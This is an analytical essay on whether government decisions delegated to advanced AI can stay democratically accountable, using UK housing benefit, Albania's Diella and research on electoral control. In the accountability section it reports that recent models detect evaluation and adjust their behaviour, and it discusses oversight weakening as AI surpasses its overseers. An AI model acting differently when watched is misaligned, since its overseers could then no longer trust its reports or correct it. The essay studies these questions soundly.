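# Democratic accountability and the delegation of government decisions to advanced AI

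## Government as a chain of delegated decisions

Governments make most of their decisions by delegation. Voters choose representatives, the representatives pass laws that leave the detail to ministers, and ministers leave individual cases to officials. Officials have left some of this work to computers for decades. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the analytic and decision work of a government official at or above expert level, could take over much more of it. This raises questions about who could still demand an explanation from whom, which of the usual restraints on power would survive, and whether better results could make up for losing the restraints that don't.

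Most of the decisions at stake are collective, meaning that they bind all members of a political community, including those who disagree. For example, when a state sets the amount of help with rent that it gives to poor tenants, a taxpayer who thinks it too generous still pays for it, and a tenant who thinks it too low cannot claim more. Officials then apply the collective decision to one person at a time. Each result is an administrative decision, which *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2023) defines as a legally binding decision on what is lawful in a specific case for a specific person or firm.

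### From the voter to the caseworker

In delegation, a principal gives an agent the power to decide on the principal's behalf, on stated terms, and can take that power back. This arrangement has two standing weaknesses. The agent knows more than the principal about the matter being decided ("information asymmetry"), and the agent may want something different ("preference divergence"). *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) takes these two problems from American administrative law and applies them to machines. Closer supervision helps only up to a point, because a principal who second-guesses every decision loses the benefit of delegating.

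Political scientists describe whole systems of government as chains of delegation. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, treats parliamentary democracy as a form of delegation that is better at avoiding bad agents than at keeping agents honest once they are in office. A later book with the same title examines four stages of delegation in 17 West European countries: from voters to representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants.

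Housing benefit in Britain is an example of this chain of delegation. At the first link, voters are the principal and members of Parliament are their agents. The terms of this delegation are loose because nobody votes on housing benefit alone. Voters can take the power back only at an election.

At the second link, Parliament is the principal and the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, a minister, is the agent. In the *Social Security Contributions and Benefits Act 1992*, Parliament set out who qualifies for Housing Benefit, broadly people on low incomes who must pay for the home they live in, and ruled out help with mortgage payments. It did not fix the amount, but provided that regulations written by the minister "shall prescribe the manner" of working out the maximum. The Secretary of State made *The Housing Benefit Regulations 2006* under powers from Parliament, then laid them before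 it.

That detail depends heavily on political choices. The Local Housing Allowance caps support for private tenants. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Housing Outlook Q4 2025* (2025), the allowance matched the median local rent when it began nationwide in 2008. In 2011 the government cut it to the 30th percentile, so that only three in ten private rents in an area were at or below it, and a year later it ended the automatic link to rents. Ministers have set the rate at the 30th percentile only twice in the past decade, according to McCulloch and Elliott's *How rent controls reduce the cost of Local Housing Allowance uprating* (2026), which estimates the upfront cost of restoring the link at £1.7 billion from 2027/28.

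The Secretary of State decided to keep Local Housing Allowance rates unchanged in 2027/28, after a review that weighed poverty, existing welfare support, the government's priorities and the public finances. The minister Stephen Timms explained this to an opposition MP in a written answer of 9 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Local Housing Allowance*, 2026). By then, nineteen charities had written to the Prime Minister asking for the freeze to be reversed (Lepone, *Call for overturn of LHA freeze*, 2026).

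The third link runs from the minister to the caseworker through the local council, which funds and administers housing benefit under the *Social Security Administration Act 1992*. The caseworker is therefore the council's agent but applies the minister's rules, and the council has its own voters. Real chains of delegation often branch like this. The caseworker's remaining task is to establish the facts (the rent, the income, who lives in the home) and apply the rate to them.

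Power diminishes as it is delegated down the chain. Those who receive it should be accountable to those above them, which means having a duty to explain their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The public, at the top of the chain, is badly placed to enforce this duty because, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out, it typically sees what its agents produce but not the judgments and compromises behind it.

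### Five levels of machine involvement

A machine can enter this chain at any link, with more or less power. Engineers have long graded how much power a machine has. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For government, the most useful test is who could still change the outcome, which gives five levels. The machine may inform, recommend, decide unless a person overrules it, decide subject to later appeal, or decide finally and set its own aims. Suppose a tenant has submitted a claim to a council, and the Secretary of State in London is about to set next year's allowance.

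An AI system that informs decisions gathers the tenant's rent and income records for the caseworker, or works out for the minister how far rents have risen. The caseworker can still change the award, and the minister can still change the rate.

When the machine recommends, it adds a conclusion, such as paying this tenant £140 a week or returning the rate to the 30th percentile. The same two people still hold the decision, but they now have a recommendation they can accept. Although they have the formal right to depart from it, we cannot infer from this how often a busy official will do so.

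At the third level, doing nothing counts as approval. The award goes out on Friday unless the caseworker stops it, and the new rate takes effect on a fixed date unless the minister or Parliament steps in. They can still change the outcome, but only before the deadline and only if they notice that something is wrong. A department can also mix levels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a design in which the department registers each AI agent with a record of the acts it may take, and anything outside that record goes to an identified officer before the agent acts.

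At the fourth level, the machine's decision takes effect, and a tenant who dislikes it must object afterwards. Claimants can ask the council to explain or reconsider the decision, or they can appeal to a tribunal, normally within a month, according to Trafford Council's *Appeals and reconsidering Housing Benefit decisions*. The tribunal is independent of the council and its ruling is binding, according to Shelter's *Housing benefit reconsiderations and appeals*. Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight, a term that Peterson (2026) uses in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. Overseers rely on outsiders to detect problems instead of looking for them, as they would in "police patrol" oversight. Fire alarm oversight takes few resources, but it does not help a tenant who does not know that the award is wrong.

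Røhl recounts that researchers described fully automated handling of minor traffic offences and student grants in the Netherlands as early as 2002. In Britain, the *Social Security Act 1998* allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. This power covers Universal Credit, the national benefit that now supports 1.7 million households in private rented homes, but not housing benefit, which councils decide. However, the Secretary of State's department told critics that it automated processing steps and not decisions, according to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021).

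Appeals protect people against the misapplication of a rule much more than against the rule itself. Trafford Council lists Local Housing Allowance rates among the things that claimants cannot appeal, and the *Child Support, Pensions and Social Security Act 2000* excludes appeals over an amount that follows from "the rate of benefit provided for by law". A court may consider whether the minister acted lawfully, but a tenant who simply thinks the rate is too low has to go to an MP, join a campaign or vote. So if an AI system set the rate and the existing tribunal were the only check on it, nobody could appeal against the rate.

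At the fifth level, no caseworker, tribunal or minister can reverse the machine's decision, and the machine also chooses the purposes that the decision serves. It would decide which allowance best keeps tenants in their homes within a budget, and also whether keeping them there should be the aim. The highest courts already make final decisions, but under laws that other people write, and parliaments already set aims, but only until the next election. The fifth level gives both powers to one agent. People could then change an outcome only by taking back the power itself, which may no longer be possible.

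*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice that developers make separately from capability. An excellent system that must consult its user before every step therefore has less autonomy than a mediocre one that runs unattended. Governments thus choose how much autonomy to give AI systems, even as those systems become more capable.

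*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) objects to scales like this one, which sort systems by their role in a decision, because they group very different systems together. A system that "suggests" may produce a bare risk score or several paragraphs of text. The paper instead sorts systems by technology, from hand-coded rules to AI agents, because an official can do different things with each. The objection is valid but limited. The five levels do show who may change a decision, but they don't show whether that person would understand the decision well enough to want to change it.

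### Tasks, policy choices and final authority

Much of the argument about AI in government conflates three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether to automate a task, that is, to have a machine do work whose rules and purpose people have already fixed, such as computing an award from the rent, the income and the published rate. The second is whether to delegate a policy choice, such as whether to set that rate at the median rent, set it at the 30th percentile, or freeze it for another year. The third is whether to hand over final authority over a society's direction, which is what "handover" means in this debate.

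Whether a machine is making policy does not depend on how much of the work it does. It can issue thousands of awards at the fourth level without making any policy, but if the minister signs whatever a machine recommends at the second level, that machine can in effect make policy.

The choice of a rate shows why a policy choice differs from a difficult calculation. With better forecasts, the Secretary of State would know more precisely what £1.7 billion buys and how many tenants would keep their homes, but would still have to decide how much a tenant's home should count against a tax rise or a hospital. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that such trade-offs require a democratic legitimation that technical systems, "no matter how capable, cannot supply", and warns of "values laundering", the passing off of a moral choice as neutral computation. It proposes that AI identify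 the winners and losers from each option and that democratic institutions make the choice. Ministers can launder values too, behind phrases such as "fiscal context", but that is a better reason to make the choice openly, whoever makes it, than to give it to a machine.

In practice, carrying out a task can involve making policy. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses benefits to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. The rule looks neutral but may discriminate against women on maternity leave, so a programmer who wrote it would have made social policy, quite possibly without noticing.

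Handing control of society to AI raises a different kind of question from delegating a particular task to it, and AI companies have begun to argue about it in public. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected to press coverage that he thought confused the two (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

### Alignment and the capabilities of late 2026

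Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what those it serves intend or value. Misalignment is a form of the long-standing principal-agent problem, in which an agent's goals differ from those of the principal who delegates to it, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats it as such. The paper also reports that delegation can change how the principal behaves. In bargaining experiments, people behaved more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent, while other studies found that delegating made people more selfish and more willing to cheat.

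An AI system in a chain of delegation may be aligned with one party but not another. A council's AI could follow the minister's rules exactly even where those rules depart from what voters want, and the company that built it may have its own interests. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that aligning AI with the public good would make oversight of its decisions less necessary. That may be right, but the public would first need a way to know that the system was aligned, which is the same information asymmetry.

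The higher levels have become a practical question because AI systems can now do so much of an official's work. Older government software did one job by fixed rules. Peterson describes how language models, the AI systems that read and write text, can interpret documents across many kinds of case, draft official letters, summarise records, turn a policy into working instructions and write the code that carries it out. AI agents can also plan a series of actions and carry them out with software tools, so one system can take a claim from application form to award letter. AI companies are automating increasingly complex work from beginning to end, including writing software. Castro relays reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had asked whether some of their companies' newest internal models could be released safely. The models still fail in ways that are hard to see from outside, so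 Peterson thinks governments can use them only with checks and records in place. It is debatable whether any of them could do the whole of a senior official's job, but a government that wanted a machine to decide housing claims, or to draft next year's rates with the supporting analysis, could start work on it now.

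## What accountability requires, and whether an AI can be held to account

The chain from voter to caseworker depends on people being able to demand an account of how others have used the power they were given. The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, which describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

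### The parts of Bovens's definition

The freeze on Britain's Local Housing Allowance illustrates each part. The actor is whoever took the action in question, here the Secretary of State who kept the rates unchanged. The forum is the body the actor must answer to, and one actor usually answers to several. Parliament can ask the Secretary of State whether the freeze was wise, a court can ask only whether it was lawful, and auditors can ask how the money was spent.

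The forum then needs information about what the actor did and why. It must also be able to question the actor, which a press release does not allow. When a minister gave Parliament reasons for the freeze in a written answer, an MP who found them inadequate could ask again. Next, the forum judges whether the conduct was acceptable. Consequences may be formal, such as dismissal or a court order that cancels the decision, or informal, such as bad publicity and a stalled career. Bovens requires only that the actor may face consequences. A forum that approves of the conduct will impose none, but an actor who could never face any is only supplying information and is not being held to account.

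*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reduces accountability to three conditions (information, debate and judgment) and counts the power to impose consequences as part of judgment. All three describe a relation, so calling an official "accountable" makes little sense without saying to whom and for what.

### Responsibility, responsiveness, transparency and control

People often use "accountability" for similar things, such as moral responsibility, which means deserving praise or blame for something. But a person can be accountable without being to blame. A minister who took office last week must answer to Parliament for a payment error the department made last year, and may have to resign over it, although nobody thinks the minister caused it.

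Responsiveness means doing what people want. A king who reads petitions and grants most of them is responsive but not accountable, because his subjects cannot question him about the ones he refuses. An AI system that adjusted policy each night to match opinion polls would be responsive but unaccountable for the same reason.

Transparency means that outsiders can see what an institution does. It can exist without a forum, as when a department publishes all its spreadsheets but nobody has the power to demand an explanation. A forum can also work in private. Britain's intelligence agencies answer to a parliamentary committee that hears most of its evidence in closed sessions, so the public sees little of the account they give.

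Control is the power to determine what someone or something does. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee can question a department about money it wasted and condemn it in a report, but they could not have stopped the department from spending it. A council that can switch off its benefits software has full control over a system that gives no account of what it does. Much of the debate about AI confuses control with accountability, though a promise that people will be able to switch a system off is only a promise of control.

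### A central bank, a jury and a president in a final term

Democracies already give great power to people who fit Bovens's definition poorly. At the Bank of England, a committee sets interest rates without asking ministers. The governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor when inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, and MPs question committee members in public. The consequences for officials are much weaker than these duties to explain, since a governor serves a single eight-year term and nobody may dismiss one for a poor forecast. Officials still risk their reputations, and Parliament can end the Bank's independence by rewriting its statute, even if the officials keep their jobs.

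An English jury is almost completely unaccountable. It gives no reasons, it is usually a crime for jurors to reveal their discussions, and judges have had no power to punish jurors for a verdict since *Bushell's Case* in 1670. An appeal court can quash a conviction, but the jurors don't have to answer for it. Most people accept this because twelve people chosen at random decide one case, in which they have no stake, and then go home. An unaccountable decision can therefore still be legitimate, and anyone who objects to AI decision-makers because they are unaccountable has to explain why the exemption for juries should not extend to them. One fairly good answer is scale, since a system that decided every housing claim in the country would hold its power continuously and repeat any mistake across thousands of homes.

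An American president in a second term cannot run for the office again. Voters can still judge the president, but they have lost their main sanction, though how much the threat of losing office restrains politicians is an empirical question. Congress can still investigate, impeach and remove the president, and courts can strike down the president's orders. The same person thus remains accountable to one forum after largely ceasing to be accountable to another.

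### The argument that nobody can hold an AI to account

The main argument against leaving public decisions to AI is short:

1. Accountability for a decision needs an actor that can answer for it and bear consequences.
2. An AI system can do neither.
3. So decisions left to an AI system are unaccountable.

The first premise follows from Bovens's definition, but it leaves open what counts as bearing consequences. Courts fine companies even though companies have no feelings, but a fine works largely because it reaches managers and shareholders who mind losing money. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a digital agent could be accountable without being responsible, and that people could censure it by modifying it, disconnecting it from networks or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*,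 reply that these are ordinary cybersecurity take-downs, and that we might as well say swatting a fly holds it responsible.

Who is right depends on what consequences are for. If they are meant to put things right, modifying a machine may work better than reprimanding an official, but if they are meant to give the actor a reason to behave well beforehand, the actor has to care what happens to it. Floridi and Sanders describe a useful form of control that a government using AI would certainly want, but it doesn't supply the relation Bovens had in mind.

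The second premise makes two claims, and the weaker is that an AI system cannot answer questions about its decisions. A language model can explain a benefit award in plain words and answer follow-up questions, but its explanation may not report what actually produced the decision. Rost points out that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to a model's internal workings and training logs does not solve the problem. Ministers also invent reasons afterwards and behave better in front of a committee. But a committee can question a minister's colleagues, read the emails and rely on long experience of why people lie, whereas it has no comparable experience with a new model.

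Schmitz and Bryson make a stronger case about consequences. Officials respond to penalties because they value their liberty, rank and limited time, and they cannot switch these concerns off. Developers can build an AI system that responds to incentives, but they can just as easily remove that response, as can an operator or an attacker. Any of them can also replace the memories it depends on. Even a fear of deletion could be removed. It is also hard to say whom a penalty would fall on. If a ministry replaces version 4 of a model with version 5 after a scandal, it has changed its software but may not have dismissed anyone.

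A developer might one day build a system with lasting aims that nobody could edit. Schmitz and Bryson think even that system would be unfit for a bureaucracy, because people can enforce rules on one another only while they have roughly similar power and motives. They conclude that nobody could ever rationally treat a digital system as a legal or moral agent. "Ever" seems too strong for an argument that rests on how engineers build these systems. Still, such a system would be unattractive, because fixing its concerns more firmly would make it a better candidate for punishment but also harder to correct.

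So the second premise holds for the systems governments could use today, mainly because of consequences. But the conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that nobody else can answer for what the system decided.

### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias defended something close to that missing premise in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what it did. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour, and at some point neither maker nor operator has enough control to deserve blame for what it does. The machine cannot be blamed either, which leaves nobody responsible.

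Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and could not have predicted this choice. The commander sent the weapon but did not pick its target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths in it.

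Governments had a similar difficulty long before they had learning machines. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" to describe how so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. AI adds more contributors, which Schmitz and Bryson list as developers, data generators, procurers, deployers, users and overseers, often in several organisations. Thompson's remedy was to trace what each person knew and did. This does not close Matthias's gap, because an inquiry could establish every contribution and still find that nobody had enough control.

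Both problems concern blame, but someone can be held accountable without being at fault. Parliaments dealt with the problem of many hands partly by making the minister answer for the whole department, whoever was to blame. A legislature could likewise decide in advance that a named official answers for everything a given AI system does, so that someone is accountable even if a responsibility gap leaves no one to blame.

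This solution risks making the named official what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a machine they had little control over. The official may have to resign without having been able to improve any of the machine's decisions, and the next official will inherit the same machine.

### Keeping accountability with the people who delegate

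Schmitz and Bryson offer the fullest version of the reply that humans can remain accountable. They compare an AI system to the procedures and files of a bureaucracy. An official may point to a procedure to justify a decision, but nobody thinks the procedure itself is to blame. Their framework has three rules:

- Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that an AI system makes or affects. The people in those lines need room to decide as well as something to lose, and the lines must lead back to someone who answers to the public.
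- Ensure that people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
- Introduce AI only where it does not weaken the bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law faithfully or to keep the state stable over the long term.

The third rule reflects a worry about uniformity. Officials with different consciences sometimes question an instruction or report wrongdoing, and a department that relied on one company's AI model would have fewer people to do so.

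Schmitz and Bryson use "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they mistakenly treat a machine as the responsible party. They think these sinks result from design choices. A government does not have to buy a system that keeps no records or give it a human face.

Two of Rost's cases support them. The American Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025. Manufacturers submit evidence, advisory committees question it in public, and the agency can order a recall, none of which requires an account from the device itself. Rost rates accountability there as strong. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is technically much simpler, yet Rost rates accountability for it as strained. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret, and no forum exists in which the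 company or the courts must explain the program's errors. These are one analyst's ratings, but it is hard to attribute the difference to the technology, since the simpler program has the lower rating.

Whether the reply works for more capable systems depends on whether the delegator can roughly foresee the system's decisions and correct them. Either ability alone may be enough. Suppose a benefits system starts refusing tenants who have two part-time jobs. If the minister could not have predicted the refusals but could reverse them, and took six months to do so, Parliament can reasonably ask why. If the minister knew the refusals would happen and could not stop the system once it was running, Parliament can ask why it was switched on.

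Holding the delegator to account fails where the delegator could neither foresee the decision nor correct it. The minister still answers for having delegated recklessly, but that gives the public only an account of the original delegation. A tenant whom the system refuses in its tenth year wants to know why, and wants someone to put it right. The minister who signed the contract may have retired by then, and the current one can neither explain the refusal nor reverse it.

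Schmitz and Bryson accept part of this, saying that nobody can legitimately credit or blame a person for outputs that no human can verify, at least to within a range of certainty set in advance. But they expect verification to remain possible as long as people can read the laws that go into the bureaucracy and the outcomes that come out. This is too optimistic, because a person can often read an answer without being able to tell whether it is right. Any caseworker can check an award against the published rate. But if a system recommends one rate for Leeds over another because it will prevent more evictions in five years, the minister can read the recommendation and may still have no independent way to check it. Rost argues that all oversight requires an overseer who can evaluate the work, and that this condition is less likely to hold as the system's abilities surpass the overseer's. On that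 view, Schmitz and Bryson's framework suits automating tasks under fixed rules much better than delegating policy choices.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than any other country in giving a machine a title normally held by a person who must answer to parliament. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. By that September, the Albanian Government had counted 972,000 interactions with it, and 36,000 recently issued documents carried its digital seal. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He promised that public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible".

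Diella's legal role was much more modest than its title suggested. The president's decree appointing Edi Rama as prime minister also made him responsible "for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, The Independent reported. When journalists asked whether this violated the constitution, the president stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, according to CP24 (2025). Diella was not on the list of 16 cabinet members he approved on 15 September. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. The government's website nonetheless calls Diella Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

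On 18 September Rama had a video of the avatar shown in parliament. According to its script, the constitution refers to "duties, accountability, transparency", not to flesh and blood, and Diella embodied those values as strictly as any human colleague. Members could not question the video. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, Fortune (2025) reported. The opposition Democratic Party said it would take the president's decree to the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*.

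People still sign off on the last step, as Rama said in Berlin in October 2025, according to Periskopi's *Rama gives news that Sunday is "listed"* (2025). He was blunter at another event, saying "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!", as quoted in Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. There is no public evidence that Diella has made any government decision. DW found none in October 2025, and four months later the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj said much the same to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, which describes Diella as still a chatbot working within set limits. Diella is at the lowest level on the scale of machine involvement, informing people, so it offers almost no evidence about how an AI would govern.

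Diella's case does show who is held to account when an AI has the title of minister but people keep the power. The National Agency for Information Society, which built Diella, sits under the prime minister's authority. In December 2025 an Albanian anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior agency officials. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports that by August 2026 prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director, and courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but none of the accused had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. In late August police also arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure in the group (Tirana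 Times, 2026).

In a separate dispute, the actor Anila Bisha sued for €1 million in February 2026. She had signed a one-year contract that let the government use her face and voice for the e-Albania chatbot, and learned from television that she had also become the face of a minister. The defendants are the Council of Ministers, the agency, a private company and Rama, who can all appear in court and pay damages. The government rejects the claim.

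In Albania, responsibility has so far not disappeared in law. The decree names Rama, and both the prosecutors and Bisha have pursued people and institutions. Critics had predicted that responsibility would disappear, and *Albania is Showing the Perils of Outsourcing Democracy to Algorithms* (Jasperse, 2025) warned of a "responsibility vacuum" in which officials say they merely use a tool, companies say they merely provide a service, and the algorithm is only code. By accident or design, Albania has followed the first rule of Schmitz and Bryson's framework while appearing to the public to have broken it.

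It has done worse on the second rule. In October 2025 DW reported that the government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. This secrecy would matter much more if Diella began to choose between bids. Kayser-Bril argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a system nobody can audit would suit corrupt officials, because someone could alter the code or the training data to favour a bidder and leave no trace. The official who sealed the result might be honest and still have no way to notice the change.

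Rama's ambitions have grown since. In September 2026 the prime minister told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). By mid-November he had told a peace forum in Paris that Albania was aiming for public procurement done entirely with AI, as 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports. Diella has presented a new model of centralised procurement, again by video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August 2026 it had not fully set out how Diella would oversee tenders. Under the decree, Rama would have to answer for a contract awarded to the wrong company, but whether he could explain the choice to the losing bidder, or reverse it, depends on those missing details.

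## How elections and divided powers restrain those who govern

Albania's voters can vote out the prime minister who answers for Diella, which a losing bidder cannot do. Elections are the main way for voters, who are at the top of the chain of delegation, to impose consequences on those below them. Social scientists explain the effect of elections in two ways. One explanation is that the threat of losing office makes officials behave, and the other is that elections mainly put better people into office. The difference matters for AI because a threat works only on someone who minds losing, while selection might work even on an AI that doesn't mind.

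### The threat of losing office

The economist Robert Barro was the first to formally model the threat of losing office, in *The Control of Politicians* (1973). He assumed that officials act in their own interest and can profit from office, for example by overpaying contractors who reward them in return. In his model, voters set a limit on public spending and re-elect only officials who stay within it. Voters cannot demand perfect conduct, because an official who gains too little from obeying will take as much as possible now and leave office. The threat also works only if office is worth more to the official than another job, so voters may benefit from paying politicians more than is needed to fill the post.

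Barro assumed that voters can see what officials do, but Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, assumed that they see only results, which also depend on luck. In his model, voters ignore promises and re-elect an official whose performance meets a set standard. If the standard is too high, the official gives up on re-election, and if it is too low, the official makes little effort. Ferejohn thought the best standard stayed the same from term to term, but Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a paper of the same title, found an error in his analysis and showed that voters do better with a standard that becomes more lenient over time.

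To control an official in Ferejohn's model, voters need challengers who want the job, even if those challengers do nothing else. Voters also need a shared measure of success, such as the state of the whole economy. If each group votes only on its own gains, the official can play the groups off against one another and escape control.

### A worked example

Suppose that an official gains w more from each term in office than from another job. After a term of good conduct, the official wins re-election with probability p, since good officials sometimes lose. A gain next term is worth only d times the same gain now. Abuse of office brings a one-time gain R. With probability q, someone detects the abuse and the official loses the next election. If nobody detects it, the official still wins re-election with probability p.

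An official who behaves well can expect d·p·w from the next term, (d·p)²·w from the one after, and so on, which adds up to d·p·w/(1 − d·p). Abuse puts that whole sum at risk with probability q. Good conduct therefore pays when

q·d·p·w / (1 − d·p) ≥ R

With w = 1, d = 0.9 and p = 0.8, future terms are worth 0.72/0.28, or about 2.57. The table gives the largest temptation the threat can deter in several situations.

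| Situation | Limit on R |
|---|---|
| Certain detection (q = 1) | 2.57 |
| Even odds of detection (q = 0.5) | 1.29 |
| Certain detection, but good officials win only half the time (p = 0.5) | 0.82 |
| Last term | 0 |

Unpredictable elections weaken the threat of removal even when voters detect every abuse, because an official who will probably lose anyway has little to protect. In a last term, the official has no re-election to lose. Barro suggested a pension that depends on good conduct, or a party that rewards its retiring members with other posts. Some officials also want to be remembered well. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) includes this "legacy" motive in its comparison of politicians who face re-election with judges who do not, although a legacy can also consist of favours for an interest group.

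Barro found that voters can still control politicians in every term before the last, because politicians want to reach a final term in which they are unrestrained. Ferejohn objected that voters who foresee this would refuse to grant anyone a last term. The term before would then become the last, and by the same reasoning voters would lose control in every earlier term too. Ferejohn's solution was to treat the competitors as parties, which outlast their leaders and have reason to discipline them.

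### Choosing good officials

Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, contrasted the threat of being voted out with the selection of "good types", people who would serve the public even if nobody could punish them. Voters who look ahead ask which candidate will do better next term, and use the incumbent's record only as evidence. They will re-elect an incumbent who did badly if the challenger looks worse, which makes the threat less credible. Fearon thought selection explains elections better when voters see little of what politicians do but can still tell some good candidates from bad ones.

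When the threat of losing office works, bad officials imitate good ones and voters cannot tell them apart. Smart and Sturm show in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a two-term limit can leave voters better off. The limit reduces the reward for pretending, so more politicians reveal what they are like while voters can still remove them.

*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) extends this reasoning to the long run. In its model, some politicians always work hard, while the rest are opportunists who like office and dislike effort. When incentives are strong, even opportunists may work in every term, but elections can also settle into a bad pattern in which voters remove incumbents who have good reputations and opportunists repeatedly shirk. When incentives are too weak to keep opportunists working, they eventually reveal themselves and lose office, until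 voters find a good politician and keep that one permanently. Elections can therefore select good politicians even when they can't deter opportunists from shirking, given enough time and a pool that contains some good candidates.

### Evidence from mayors and governors

Brazil provides unusually good evidence on whether the threat of being voted out restrains politicians. In 2003 its federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the audit reports on 476 municipalities to measure fraudulent purchasing, diverted funds and inflated invoices. They compared 270 mayors in their first term with 206 in their second, after which the law required at least one term out of office. Corruption accounted for 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term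 mayors. After adjusting for differences between the mayors and their municipalities, they found that corruption was 27% lower under mayors who could run again.

The lottery randomized which places were audited, but not which mayors were in a second term. Second-term mayors might have been different kinds of people, or have learned how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared places where the incumbent had barely won the previous election with places where the incumbent had barely lost. They also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and with first-term mayors who had as much political experience. The gap between first- and second-term mayors remained. It did not appear in less visible kinds of mismanagement, which is what the model predicts when q is low.

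The prospect of re-election reduced corruption by 9 percentage points in municipalities without local media, but made little difference in those with local media or a public prosecutor. This may be because reporters and prosecutors restrain even a mayor who is about to leave office.

A later study of the same programme, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016), supports this. It compared municipalities that had been audited before with others facing their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and legal action against corruption there was 20% more likely. The study estimated that 94% of the reduction came from consequences other than lost votes, such as prosecution and damage to reputation, though that figure depends heavily on its model. Diaz (2023), in *Mayors Reduce Spending in Response to Increased Monitoring to Minimize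 Electoral Backlash*, argues that voters still matter, because mayors act in advance to avoid punishment at the polls.

Term limits provide evidence of how elections affect American state governors. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor could not run again. The effect faded when they extended the data to the mid-1990s. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, suggested that this was because many states had moved from one-term to two-term limits, so more last-term governors had already won re-election and had more experience.

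Alt and colleagues made two comparisons to separate the effect of being able to run again from the effect of selection and experience. They first compared governors in the same term, only some of whom could run again. Taxes and spending per person were about 3% to 5% lower under first-term governors who could run again than under those who could not, and economic growth was nearly 0.7 percentage points higher. They then compared governors who could not run again but were in different terms, and found that selection and experience together had a similar effect on taxes and spending. Whether lower taxes and spending mean better government is debatable, since some voters want more public services.

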